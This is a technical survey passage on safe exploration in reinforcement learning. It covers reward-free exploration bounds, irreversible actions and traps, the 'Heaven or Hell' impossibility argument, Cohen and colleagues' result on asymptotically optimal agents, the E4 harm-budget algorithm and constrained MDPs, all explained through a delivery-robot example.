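Exploring without regard to reward is wasteful when there is one reward to maximise, but designers often change a reward function several times before the agent behaves as they want. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed collecting the data once, before anyone has chosen a reward. Their algorithm has four steps:

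1. For each state and each step of the episode, pretend that being in that state at that step pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Use an existing algorithm to learn policies that get there.
2. Run these policies in random order and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recordings.
4. When someone supplies a reward function, plan with these estimates, without taking any further steps in the environment.

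With high probability, the resulting policies are within ε of the best for every reward function, however many there are. The number of exploration episodes is at most of order

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε,

and Jin and colleagues prove that any such method needs at least the order of S²AH²/ε² in the worst case. They treat the second term of the upper bound as minor, but it is the larger one until ε falls below about 1/(S²H²). With ten states and ten steps, that is one in 10,000.

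The best methods for a single known reward need a number of samples that grows linearly with the number of states, S. Exploring without knowing the reward takes about S times as many. If the other factors were equal, exploring a ten-state problem once would take fewer samples than learning each reward function from scratch only if there were more than about ten reward functions.

Newer work has reduced the number of extra samples that separate phases require. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves on Jin and colleagues' upper bound with a simpler algorithm, a variant of Fiechter's from 1994. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses features to extend reward-free exploration to environments with too many states to list. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that reward-free exploration needs no extra samples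 in linear MDPs, where transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) adds safety constraints to the exploration phase.

Without such constraints, the agent has to explore almost every state it can reach. Jin and colleagues let it neglect a state at a given step only if no policy reaches that state then with a probability of at least ε/(2SH²). For a robot with four states (S), four steps (H) and a tolerance (ε) of 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.08%. E3 could ignore a hatch that opens once in a thousand tries, but this robot has to explore what is behind it. It also has to try every action there many times, since any of them might matter for some future reward.

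### Whether a separate phase is safer

A separate exploration phase can be easier to supervise. An operator can schedule it for a night when the building is empty, watch the robot throughout and stop it if something goes wrong. With R-max, the robot can explore at any time. Strehl and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee for such algorithms doesn't limit when the agent makes its mistakes. If an R-max robot goes through a rarely open hatch after three years of operation, all the actions on the other side are unknown to it, so it starts trying them.

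An explicit switch prevents this only if learning stops. The version of E3 that keeps running also returns to balanced wandering whenever it reaches an unknown state. Operators can supervise R-max too. Before each plan runs, they can use the agent's model to calculate the probability that the plan will reach something unknown, and send someone to watch if that probability is high. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest bounding this probability to recognise when the model is accurate enough, though they warn that bounding it is harder in games, where it also depends on the opponent's behaviour. Operators can also run a blended algorithm for the number of episodes in its PAC bound and then freeze the policy.

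E3 has a clearer advantage if the operator stops exploration early, because its exploitation plan is pessimistic about unknown states. If the storeroom is still unknown, E3's plan keeps the robot on the charger. R-max's only plan sends the robot through the door for a predicted 1.76, even if there is a lift shaft behind it. The operator would have to replace R-max's optimistic values with pessimistic ones before using its model.

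Separating the phases does not reduce the number of dangerous actions. Both algorithms still try the stairs repeatedly, and a supervisor who only watches will not prevent any falls. Separation can even increase the harm. If the two slot machines were medical treatments, the best switching rule would give the worse one to about 1,380 patients during the trial, and the blended method would give it to about 690. Afterwards, the switching rule would almost never give it to anyone, while the blended method would still do so occasionally. Here, separation roughly doubles the harm but confines nearly all of it to a known period.

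R-max can also use what people already know about a danger. Strehl and colleagues let the designer set an upper limit on the value of each action before learning starts. If the limit for the stairs is zero and the robot has something better to do, it never tries them. E3's exploration plan ignores value, so the designer would have to remove the stairs from the robot's options.

A supervisor can prevent falls by intervening, but this changes what the agent learns. Suppose someone steps in front of the robot whenever it heads for the stairs. If the robot doesn't count the blocked attempts, the corridor never becomes known and the switching test keeps sending it back. If it does count them, it learns that driving towards the stairs leaves it safely in the corridor, which is true only while the supervisor is there. Removing the stairs from the robot's options avoids both problems, and the guarantee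 applies to the best policy that doesn't use them, but someone has to recognise the danger before the robot gets there. The supervisor could instead stop the phase after the first fall, but that helps only if the robot survives it.

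## Actions that cannot be undone

A robot that survives a fall needs repairs and loses time, while one that is destroyed loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Most of the guarantees so far cover only survivable falls, either because they rely on the assumption that every fall is survivable or because they use a measure of success that ignores falls that aren't.

### Traps, one-way doors and the diameter

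An action is irreversible if it can take the agent to a state from which no policy leads back. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an MDP as communicating if, for any two states, some policy has a nonzero chance of getting from one to the other. A communicating MDP therefore contains no irreversible actions.

The building with three rooms is communicating. Suppose its hall also has a cupboard that the robot can enter but never leave, and the robot earns nothing inside. The cupboard is a trap, so the building is no longer communicating.

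The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the quickest policy for each pair of states. In the original building, it is 2.25, because the robot needs one step to get from the hall to the corridor and an average of 1.25 tries to get through the sticky door. The diameter would be 101 if the door opened only once in 100 tries, and it is infinite with the cupboard.

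The diameter appears in the regret bound of UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer designed for a single run without resets. After T steps in a communicating MDP, its regret is at most of order D × S × √(AT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the robot over a million steps is about 9,500 with the ordinary door and 430,000 with the very sticky one. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduced the dependence on D to its square root, which lowers these figures to about 5,200 and 35,000. With the cupboard, both bounds are infinite, so neither limits the regret.

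Some harmful actions can be undone, but only slowly. If a robot falls downstairs and takes 500 steps to get back up, it loses at most 500 in reward, or 0.0005 per step over a million steps. A robot trapped in the cupboard can lose 1 per step for the rest of the run. The distinction matters less in short runs. With 200 steps left, a fall that takes 500 steps to recover from is as bad as a trap, because the run ends before the robot can recover.

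Some irreversible actions are harmless. A robot that rolls out of its shipping crate can't get back in, but it doesn't need to. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent is bound to leave some states for good and can move freely among all the others. The diameter of such an MDP is infinite, but *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an algorithm, TUCRL, whose regret depends only on the diameter of the part where the agent can move freely. *REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, roughly the most reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state if it acts optimally from then on.

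Neither result covers the cupboard, which belongs to the general class of multichain MDPs, where the agent's choices can confine it to one region forever. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that drives down a steep slope and can't climb back, and argues that practically every real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain.

### What the guarantees promise inside a trap

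Suppose E3 controls the robot in the building with the cupboard. The hall has three untried actions, and balanced wandering always picks the least-tried action, so the robot enters the cupboard on its third visit to the hall at the latest. It then tries every action inside until the cupboard becomes a known state. The hall is still unknown, but the robot's chance of reaching it is zero, so the switching test selects exploitation. In the discounted version, E3 halts and outputs the policy of staying in the cupboard.

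This satisfies the theorem, in which Kearns and Singh promise that E3 will halt in some state i with a policy π for which

V^π(i) ≥ V*(i) − ε,

where V*(i) is the best discounted return from i. In the cupboard, V*(i) is zero. They chose this form to allow for "youthful mistakes", meaning low rewards early on, but it also excuses a mistake that ends the robot's useful life.

For average reward, Kearns and Singh first assume that a policy's long-run average is the same from every starting state. To remove this assumption, they lower the benchmark to

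max over policies π of (min over starting states i of U^π(i)),

where U^π(i) is the long-run average reward of π from i. In other words, they score each policy by its worst starting state, and E3 has to come close to the best score. Without the cupboard, going to the storeroom and staying there averages 1 from every room, so the benchmark is 1. With the cupboard, every policy averages 0 if it starts there, so the benchmark is 0 and any behaviour meets it. The benchmark would fall to 0 even if the robot had no way into the cupboard.

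DREEM's theorem covers traps only because every episode ends with a reset, so a dead state in Henaff's longest combination lock wastes at most 20 steps. The algorithm also needs the resets to learn, because it measures each misfit over n episodes that all start the same way. Without resets, an agent that knew nothing about the 20-level lock would have one attempt and almost certainly end up in a dead state. The reset also has to undo everything. If someone carries the robot upstairs but leaves its wheel bent, the next episode starts from a different state and the theorem no longer applies.

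Regret can also fail to reflect a trap, depending on which state the reference policy is evaluated from. If the reference policy starts where the agent started and follows its own path, the regret of the robot in the cupboard grows by up to 1 per step. Some guarantees instead compare the two from whatever state the agent has reached. The robot's regret then stops growing once the door locks, since no policy could do better inside the cupboard. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this counts an agent as successful after a catastrophe, provided it does as well as possible from then on.

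### Heaven or Hell

It might seem that a cleverer algorithm could avoid the cupboard and still find the storeroom. Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that no algorithm can guarantee this without a further assumption. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has to choose between two actions that it has never tried.
2. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and neither can be undone.
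3. Nothing that the agent knows or observes shows which is which.
4. Success means earning nearly as much as the best policy would have earned from the start.

Suppose two buildings are mirror images, with Heaven behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other. The agent has the same information in both, so it goes left with the same probability, p, in each. Over T steps, it can expect to lose (1 − p)T in the first building and pT in the second. The larger of these losses is at least T/2, so over 1,000 steps the agent can expect to lose at least 500 in at least one of the buildings. Neither better planning nor more data would help, because the agent makes its first useful observation after it has chosen a door.

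Suppose the agent can refuse both doors and stay in the hall for a reward of 0.3 per step. Staying guarantees that it avoids Hell, but it earns 0.7 less per step than it would in Heaven. E3 wouldn't refuse both doors anyway, because the hall stays unknown until it has tried them both.

If the agent can get out of Hell and back to the doors in 100 steps, it can try one door, see where it leads, and switch if it chose wrong. A wrong choice then loses it only about 100 steps' worth of reward, however long the run is. The problem is therefore Hell's permanence rather than its low reward.

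Of the argument's premises, the one real buildings violate most often is that the agent has no clue, because stairs are recognizable. But a clue preserves the guarantee only if it is conclusive. If the designer is 99% sure that Heaven is on the left, an agent that goes left does very well on average over the designer's uncertainty, but it still loses everything in the unlikely building. A guarantee that covers every environment in a class therefore fails as long as the class contains both buildings. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent, which couldn't tell whether home was up or down, had the same problem.

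If success means doing well from the agent's current state, then an agent in Hell counts as successful. The guarantee still holds, but only because it no longer covers the choice of door.

### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by how it gets around the problem.

- **Errors are recoverable.** The environment is communicating, or somebody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues also include regret measured from the agent's own state here, although this changes the standard of success and assumes nothing about the environment.
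- **The agent has prior knowledge.** It may know exactly which actions are catastrophic, or start with a policy that is known to be safe. An escape policy, the basis of the E4 algorithm, is knowledge of this type.
- **The agent has outside help.** It can ask a mentor before it does anything unfamiliar.

The prior knowledge an agent needs depends on the environment. The methods in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* require the transition graph, which specifies the states each action can lead to. With this graph, the robot could tell that it can't leave the cupboard. In Heaven or Hell, the graph shows that both doors are one-way, but the agent would still need to know the rewards behind them to choose between them.

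### Agents that must try everything

Heaven or Hell concerns a single choice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a related result about agents that keep learning forever. The environment never resets, and it can be any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, whether or not it is an MDP.

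An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap shrinks to zero. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced both standards. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent with a bounded horizon that meets the strong standard and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. In both definitions, the best achievable value is the best from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal.

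The theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or permanently loses the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost most of their normal abilities.

The proof, applied to the robot and the stairs, goes like this:

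1. Suppose the robot has driven down the stairs ten times and will never do so again, although it keeps passing them.
2. There is an imaginary environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh descent and then gives the maximum reward forever. A program can calculate its probabilities, so the robot has to do well there too.
3. The robot's observations are the same in both environments, so in the imaginary one it also avoids the stairs and misses the maximum reward forever. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal.
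4. The same reasoning works for any other number of descents, so an asymptotically optimal robot must go down the stairs infinitely often.
5. If each descent destroys the robot with probability at least q, its chance of surviving n descents is at most (1 − q)^n. When q is one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 descents and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

Step 3 relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. If it did, the robot might have nothing to gain from the stairs. They add that all asymptotically optimal agents proposed so far try everything even if this assumption is false. The danger must also keep recurring, in a situation that a program could recognise and with a probability that doesn't shrink towards zero. The same happens to weakly optimal agents if the situation comes up in a lasting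 share of all steps.

One objection is that the imaginary environment is absurd. Nobody believes that the eleventh fall down a staircase brings eternal bliss, and an agent that could dismiss the idea wouldn't have to test it. Cohen and colleagues chose such a broad class of environments because they want results about advanced agents in the real world, which isn't a small MDP. But the proof relies heavily on that breadth, so the theorem is better evidence against this standard of optimality than against exploration in general.

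AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given its prior beliefs about all computable environments, doesn't meet the standard and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to it never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to a maximum of 1, trying the second action once at the beginning is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

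Cohen presented the paper in a post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and advised, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen wrote that a person or another trusted entity should explore instead. In a comment, Wei Dai quoted the passage about AIXI and asked why the paper still drew its main conclusion. The challenge is fair because an agent that weighs the risk of exploring against the benefit has no need to try everything. But its safety then depends on its prior beliefs, since it will still take a dangerous action if those beliefs make the action look promising.

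The word "incapacitated" also covers too much. If the building's owner puts a gate across the stairs, the robot permanently loses the ability to fall down them. Under the theorem, this counts as incapacitation, just as getting stuck in a cupboard does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity.

The theorem doesn't apply to E3, which tries each action a limited number of times, but the limit is too high to protect the robot. Even Kakade's reduced visit count was about 100,000 in the earlier example, ignoring constant factors. If the robot goes down the stairs that often and each descent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it, it has practically no chance of surviving. If the chance were one in a million, it would survive about 90% of the time.

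### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask whether an agent without a mentor can avoid disasters if it is allowed to do nothing. In each round, the agent receives a list of n numbers as input and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

The agent knows that committing is beneficial for one familiar input, the origin, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar inputs have similar results. This knowledge rules out a pure Heaven or Hell problem. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is and limits how harmful committing could be.

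Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. If the inputs are spread so widely that their average distance is infinite, committing in the first round regardless of the input has an infinite expected loss for some reward functions. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once commit in this way.

They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input lies 1,000 units away, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent can't find out which by abstaining. Committing once to find out risks losing 999, while always abstaining may mean missing a total gain of 1,000. With no familiar inputs to learn from, the agent faces the same problem as in Heaven or Hell.

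The algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius ln T around the origin, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits inside a cube until the average reward there is so low that, even allowing for error, committing must be harmful. For a million one-dimensional inputs with L = 1, the radius is about 13.8, so no single commit has an expected loss above about 14. The agent still makes harmful commits inside the ball, but each does little enough harm that the agent can make up for it.

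For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the price of abstaining outside the ball. The bound grows more slowly than T, but only just. With one-dimensional inputs and L + σ² = 1, the first term is about 1.9 million after a million rounds, ignoring constants, although an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. After a billion rounds, the term is about 430 million, or 0.43 per round.

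The algorithm must know L and σ, and abstaining must be safe, which it isn't for a car in the fast lane. Liaw and Plaut also point out that their model has no traps. Each commit affects only its own round, and any one loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. A robot trapped in a cupboard, by contrast, would lose reward in every later round.

### Learning which actions are reversible

Some researchers have tried to let the agent learn which actions it can undo. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, describe an earlier method by Grinsztajn that uses the order of events. If one state nearly always comes after another in the agent's experience, the change is probably irreversible, whereas if each comes first about half the time, the agent can probably go back and forth. They object that the estimate depends on how the agent happens to behave, so an agent that never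 goes back through an ordinary door may conclude that it can't.

Sorstkins and colleagues instead measure directly how often the agent gets back to a state it has left. After each action, the agent checks whether it returns to the previous state within K steps. It keeps a running average of the results, Φ, for each state-action pair and reduces the reward by λ(1 − Φ), so an action from which it never returns carries the full penalty λ. Φ also depends on the agent's policy, and will be low if the agent could return but has no reason to. If an action turns out much worse than expected, a rollback puts the agent back in the previous state.

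In CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In Taxi, another small grid world, it removed at least 99.9% of illegal actions. But tests with parts of the method switched off showed that nearly all the benefit came from the rollback, which needs a simulator or some other way to restore the previous state. The tasks are also poor tests of irreversibility because, in the standard versions, an agent that falls off the cliff loses points and returns to the start, and one that attempts an illegal pick-up or drop-off in Taxi only loses points.

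*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to tell reversible states from irreversible ones, for robots that occasionally get an outside reset. In its simulated tasks, an object may fall off a table or a running robot may flip onto its back. Whenever someone resets the agent, the algorithm uses binary search to find where the agent became stuck. Every state after that point is also irreversible, so about ten labels are enough for a run of 1,000 states. The classifier learns from these labels to recognise similar states in later trials.

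Both methods learn about a trap only after the agent has entered it, so the agent must be rescued the first time. Camera images might provide an earlier warning. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested whether models can recognise irreversible states from such images in simulated manipulation tasks. Asking a general vision-language model directly was almost useless. A simple linear classifier trained on a vision model's internal features was highly accurate, so the images contained the relevant information. But such detectors failed on structurally different types of task, because each type goes wrong in visually different ways. A detector trained to recognise objects about to roll off a table may therefore miss a door that is about to lock itself.

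## A harm budget and an escape policy: the E4 algorithm

An agent that has never encountered a trap can't learn from experience how to recognize one, but it can limit how far it goes into unfamiliar territory and keep enough of a harm budget in reserve to get back. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, add such a reserve to E3. E4 still counts visits, plans routes to unknown states and tries every action there. But each step now has a harm value as well as a reward, and the agent has to leave the unknown states while the remaining budget still covers the harm it may incur on the way back.

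### The budget

In this constrained MDP, taking action a in state s has a cost c(s, a) between 0 and a maximum c_max. The expected cost of a policy π from state s is

C_π(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where c_t is the cost t steps later and γ is the discount factor. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most the budget, d.

E4 learns in one unbroken run. At every step, whatever state the agent is in, its expected discounted cost from then on must be at most d. Past costs don't count against this budget, so it never runs out, and the constraint limits the rate of harm but not the lifetime total. With γ = 0.98 and d = 25, for example, the agent may incur a cost of 0.5 at every step forever, because 0.5/(1 − 0.98) = 25. Over a million steps, that adds up to 500,000.

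### A trip into the unknown and back

E4 starts with a set of states that the agent already knows, and repeats a cycle:

1. In a known state, the agent computes an exploitation plan and an exploration plan, as in E3, but both must keep their expected cost within a share of the budget. If the exploitation plan is near-optimal among policies within budget, the agent follows it.
2. Otherwise, it follows the exploration plan for up to T steps, or until it reaches an unknown state.
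3. In the unknown states, it uses balanced wandering for as long as it can afford to return.
4. It then switches to the escape policy, which takes it back to the known states as quickly as possible.
5. Before the next trip, it spends T steps on a low-cost "safe return" policy that stays among the known states, such as sitting on the charger.

Since the agent rarely knows the best achievable return, Bossens and Bishop suggest using E3's switching test to choose between the two plans.

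E4 corrects one of E3's faults by limiting harm in the exploration plan, so known harm on the way to an unfamiliar room now counts against the budget. Each of the two plans has a limit 2ε below its share of the budget, to allow for errors in the model and for harm after step T.

The paper works through an example with a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.98 and d = 25. The agent has incurred a total cost of 4.5 in the known states and reserves 5 for costs after it gets back. This leaves 17.53 for the unknown states, slightly more than simple subtraction would give, because later costs are discounted. That is enough for 21 steps at the maximum cost, and the way back takes three, so the agent can explore for 18.

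### Planning for the worst way back

The escape policy comes from a separate planning problem that contains only the unknown states. Every step has cost c_max, and the problem ends when the agent reaches a known state. The lowest-cost plan is therefore the fastest way out.

The agent has hardly any data on how its actions work in these states, so it plans with an uncertainty set. For each action in each state, this set contains every next-state distribution that the agent considers possible, such as all those whose total difference from its estimate is at most ψ. The agent judges an escape policy π by the least favourable dynamics P in the set, and the policy must satisfy

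max over P of C_P,π(s) ≤ d′,

where d′ is the part of the budget left for the unknown states.

While wandering, the agent keeps checking what it would cost to return after one more action, assuming the worst action and the worst dynamics. Let C be the cost so far in the unknown states, t the number of steps taken there, and W the worst-case expected cost of that return. The agent escapes as soon as

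C + γ^t × W ≥ d′ − c_max.

Subtracting c_max reserves enough for the extra action itself.

Suppose the delivery robot enters a long row of unknown rooms with d′ = 10 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, ignoring discounting. The designer can promise only that an attempt to move back one room works at least half the time. In the worst case, each room on the way back therefore takes two tries on average. If every step of wandering takes the robot one room further in and costs 1, the check gives:

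| Rooms from the known area | Cost so far | Worst-case return after one more step | Total, including that step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Keep wandering |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Keep wandering |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 11 | Escape |

The robot turns back in the third room. The return from there causes at most 6 units of harm on average, for a total of 8. If the first two steps had caused no harm, the total for the next room would have been 9, and the robot could have entered it.

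The check covers every action because balanced wandering may require any of them, so one possibly unsafe action ends the visit. Suppose the first room has a cupboard and the designer can't rule out that its door locks. The worst-case return exceeds the budget, and the robot leaves at once. It avoids the cupboard but learns nothing about the room's other actions. The room stays unknown, and once everything else is known, the exploration plan keeps sending the robot back to it.

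### What the theorem promises

The theorem makes a promise about the final policy and another about the learning period.

- With probability at least 1 − δ, E4 returns a policy whose expected cost is at most d and whose expected return is within ε of the best that any policy within the budget can achieve. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon 1/(1 − γ), the largest reward, the largest cost, 1/ε and 1/δ.
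- With probability at least 1 − (U × A × δ_ψ + δ), the agent's expected discounted cost is at most d from every state it is in while learning. Here U is the number of unknown states, A the number of actions, and δ_ψ the chance that the uncertainty set for one action in one state misses the true dynamics.

E3 has no counterpart to E4's guarantee about learning, but the bounds are otherwise similar because E4 uses E3's fourth-power visit count. Bossens and Bishop write out the constants that Kearns and Singh left implicit. In their other worked example, a ten-by-ten grid with γ = 0.99, the formula requires roughly 10³² visits before a square is known, taking ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1. They suggest ways to reduce this number, such as starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it later. In the worst case, each successful trip yields only one step of wandering, and every trip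 has its own escape budget, so the theorem permits enormous total harm.

The guarantee of polynomial computing time depends on a planner that can handle a cost limit and an uncertainty set at once. Bossens and Bishop propose four approaches but do not fully work out any of them. For example, their linear programme ignores uncertainty about the dynamics, so they warn that the agent may get stuck in the unknown states for longer than predicted. They leave a full analysis of the dynamic programming versions to later research.

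Bossens and Nitanda have since analysed a planner for such problems in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025). With T samples, its error shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. They assume that, for every model in the uncertainty set, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. In their experiments, the planner was significantly more robust to changes in the dynamics than the baselines.

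Bossens and Bishop give proofs and worked examples for E4 itself but no experiments, so they did not measure how often the budget holds in practice or how much exploration it allows.

### What the designer has to know in advance

The uncertainty sets must contain the true dynamics but be tight enough for an escape policy to exist. In the row of rooms, suppose the designer can promise only that moving back works one time in five. Taking one more step and then returning could do up to 11 units of harm, so the robot leaves the first room without trying anything. If the designer can promise only one time in twenty, even the return from the first room may do 20 units of harm, and no escape policy fits the budget. Promising too much is worse. If the designer promises that moving back works half the time when it really works one time in twenty, the robot goes to the third room and needs 60 steps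 on average to get out.

Data can't supply these uncertainty sets early on, because the unknown states are by definition the ones with little data. With a standard statistical formula, an agent in a grid of 100 squares would have to try an action about 40 times before its uncertainty set ruled anything out. Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that such sets are too broad and suggest relying on prior knowledge. In their grid, an expert describes how moves work in the open and next to each wall, and assumes that moves fail at most 10% of the time, while the true rate is 5%.

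The chances of error also add up. At the start, there are 455 sets, one for each of the five actions in each of the grid's 91 unknown squares. If each set has a 0.1% chance of missing the truth, the theorem allows a chance of more than 45% that the agent exceeds its budget.

Even with perfect sets, the theorem has to assume that there are no traps the agent could fall into. The proof requires the budget for the unknown states to cover at least D + 1 steps at maximum cost, where D is the diameter, and a trap makes the diameter infinite. E4 also computes its escape policy only after the agent has arrived in an unknown state, so if the door locks behind the robot, the planner cannot find a way out.

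The same requirement means the whole budget must be more than (D + 1) × c_max. With the three-room building's diameter of 2.25, this is 3.25 times the cost of the worst possible step. If a scraped door frame costs 1 and a fall down the stairs costs 100, the budget has to be over 325, which is more than the cost of three falls. A designer who wants to allow at most a 1% chance of one fall would choose a budget of 1, which the theorem doesn't cover.

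Bossens and Bishop reply that several of these worst-case conditions can be relaxed. In many environments, getting out takes about as long as getting in, so an agent that stays near the known states doesn't need a small diameter. Their grid experiment depends on this, because the grid's opposite corners are 18 moves apart and the escape budget covers only five steps. They also suggest replacing c_max with an estimated cost plus a margin once the agent has tried an action. This would allow longer visits but wouldn't help with the first attempt, when the agent knows least about what the action does.

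### An average over many runs

When the robot in the example turns back, it has a remaining budget of 8. If moving back works half the time, the robot needs six steps on average, but in about one run in seven it needs more than eight and exceeds the budget. Bossens and Bishop state in a lemma that the escape takes at most as many steps as the budget covers, but a limit on average harm doesn't guarantee this for each run or rule out a rare disaster.

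For a user who cares about single runs, they suggest lowering the budget by three standard deviations of a run's total cost. If total costs are normally distributed, about one run in a thousand then exceeds the original budget. If the distribution is unknown, up to one in ten could. Their general upper limit on the standard deviation is too large for this to work in the earlier example. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.98, the limit is 25, so the budget of 25 would fall to 25 − 3 × 25 = −50.

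They concede that such cases need a different algorithm. E4 assumes that a run over budget is "dangerous but usually not catastrophic". They knew of no method for cases where every such run is catastrophic.

### Harm during learning in other constrained MDPs

Most other guarantees for constrained MDPs rely on resets, and the strongest also require a policy that is already known to be safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the agent such a policy along with the policy's expected cost. The agent runs only this policy until its estimates are good enough. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of return among those whose pessimistic estimate of expected cost is within the limit. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and regret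 over K episodes grows as √K.

Without a known safe policy, their other algorithm keeps the total overspending below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes K. With earlier methods, the total could grow as √K. But episodes under the limit offset those over it in this total, so many episodes can still exceed the limit.

A guarantee that holds "in every episode" can also allow the agent to run a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) builds on S-OPS, an algorithm that chooses at random between the safe policy and a new one at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy has an expected cost of 4, and the new policy's expected cost could be up to 16. S-OPS runs the safe policy with probability (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 1/2, which makes the expected cost of the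 episode at most 10. The episode counts as within the limit, although half the time the agent runs a policy whose expected cost may be 16.

The safe policy's margin (how far its cost is below the limit) determines how fast the agent can learn. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first looks for a policy with a larger margin, while keeping to the limit, and then uses that as its safe policy. If the original margin is 0.1 and the largest possible is 1, this reduces the regret bound over a million episodes from about 10,000 to about 1,010, ignoring other factors. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve the bound's dependence on the two margins and the number of episodes by more than logarithmic factors.

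Other results guarantee safety only for the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as for an ordinary MDP, if the policy may exceed the cost limit by ε. If the policy has to stay within the limit, the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which a policy can stay below the limit. With ten steps per episode and a margin of 1, that is 100 times as many episodes. In both cases, the paper bounds only the total amount by which the policies tried during learning exceed the limit.

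Guarantees are weaker still without resets. The algorithm in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) learns in a single run, and its bounds on regret and total constraint violation both grow as √T over T steps. Ignoring constants, that allows a total violation of about 1,000 over a million steps. E4 is guaranteed to stay within its harm budget throughout such a run, but only if the designer can describe the unknown states well enough to ensure a way back from them.

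## Exploring only inside a certified safe set

E4 lets the agent enter unknown states and reserves part of its harm budget for getting out. A stricter approach keeps the agent out of every state that it can't yet show to be safe. The agent starts in a few states already known to be safe, collects data there, and enters a new state only when the data imply that the state is safe too, so it can learn about a hazard such as a staircase only from a distance.

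### Policies that keep a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel built an early agent of this kind in 2012. It may follow an exploration policy only if it could return to its starting state with probability at least δ whenever someone recalled it. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so the agent uses a stricter condition that takes far less computation to check.

An agent that plans with the average of all the models it considers possible can overestimate its chance of returning safely. Suppose a cupboard door either always opens from the inside or never does, and the robot considers both equally likely. In the average model, the door opens half the time, so a robot that keeps trying almost certainly gets out, while the real robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. Moldovan and Abbeel use the average model as a shortcut, but correct for this by subtracting a penalty for every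 transition the agent is unsure about. The agent first computes the return policy with the best penalised chance of success, and then the best exploration policy that keeps this chance at δ or above.

The penalty makes the agent overcautious. In one grid world, an unseen obstacle blocks the way back with probability 20%, but the calculation doubles this to 40%. An agent that requires at least a 70% chance of being able to return (δ = 0.7) would refuse the move, although the actual chance is 80%.

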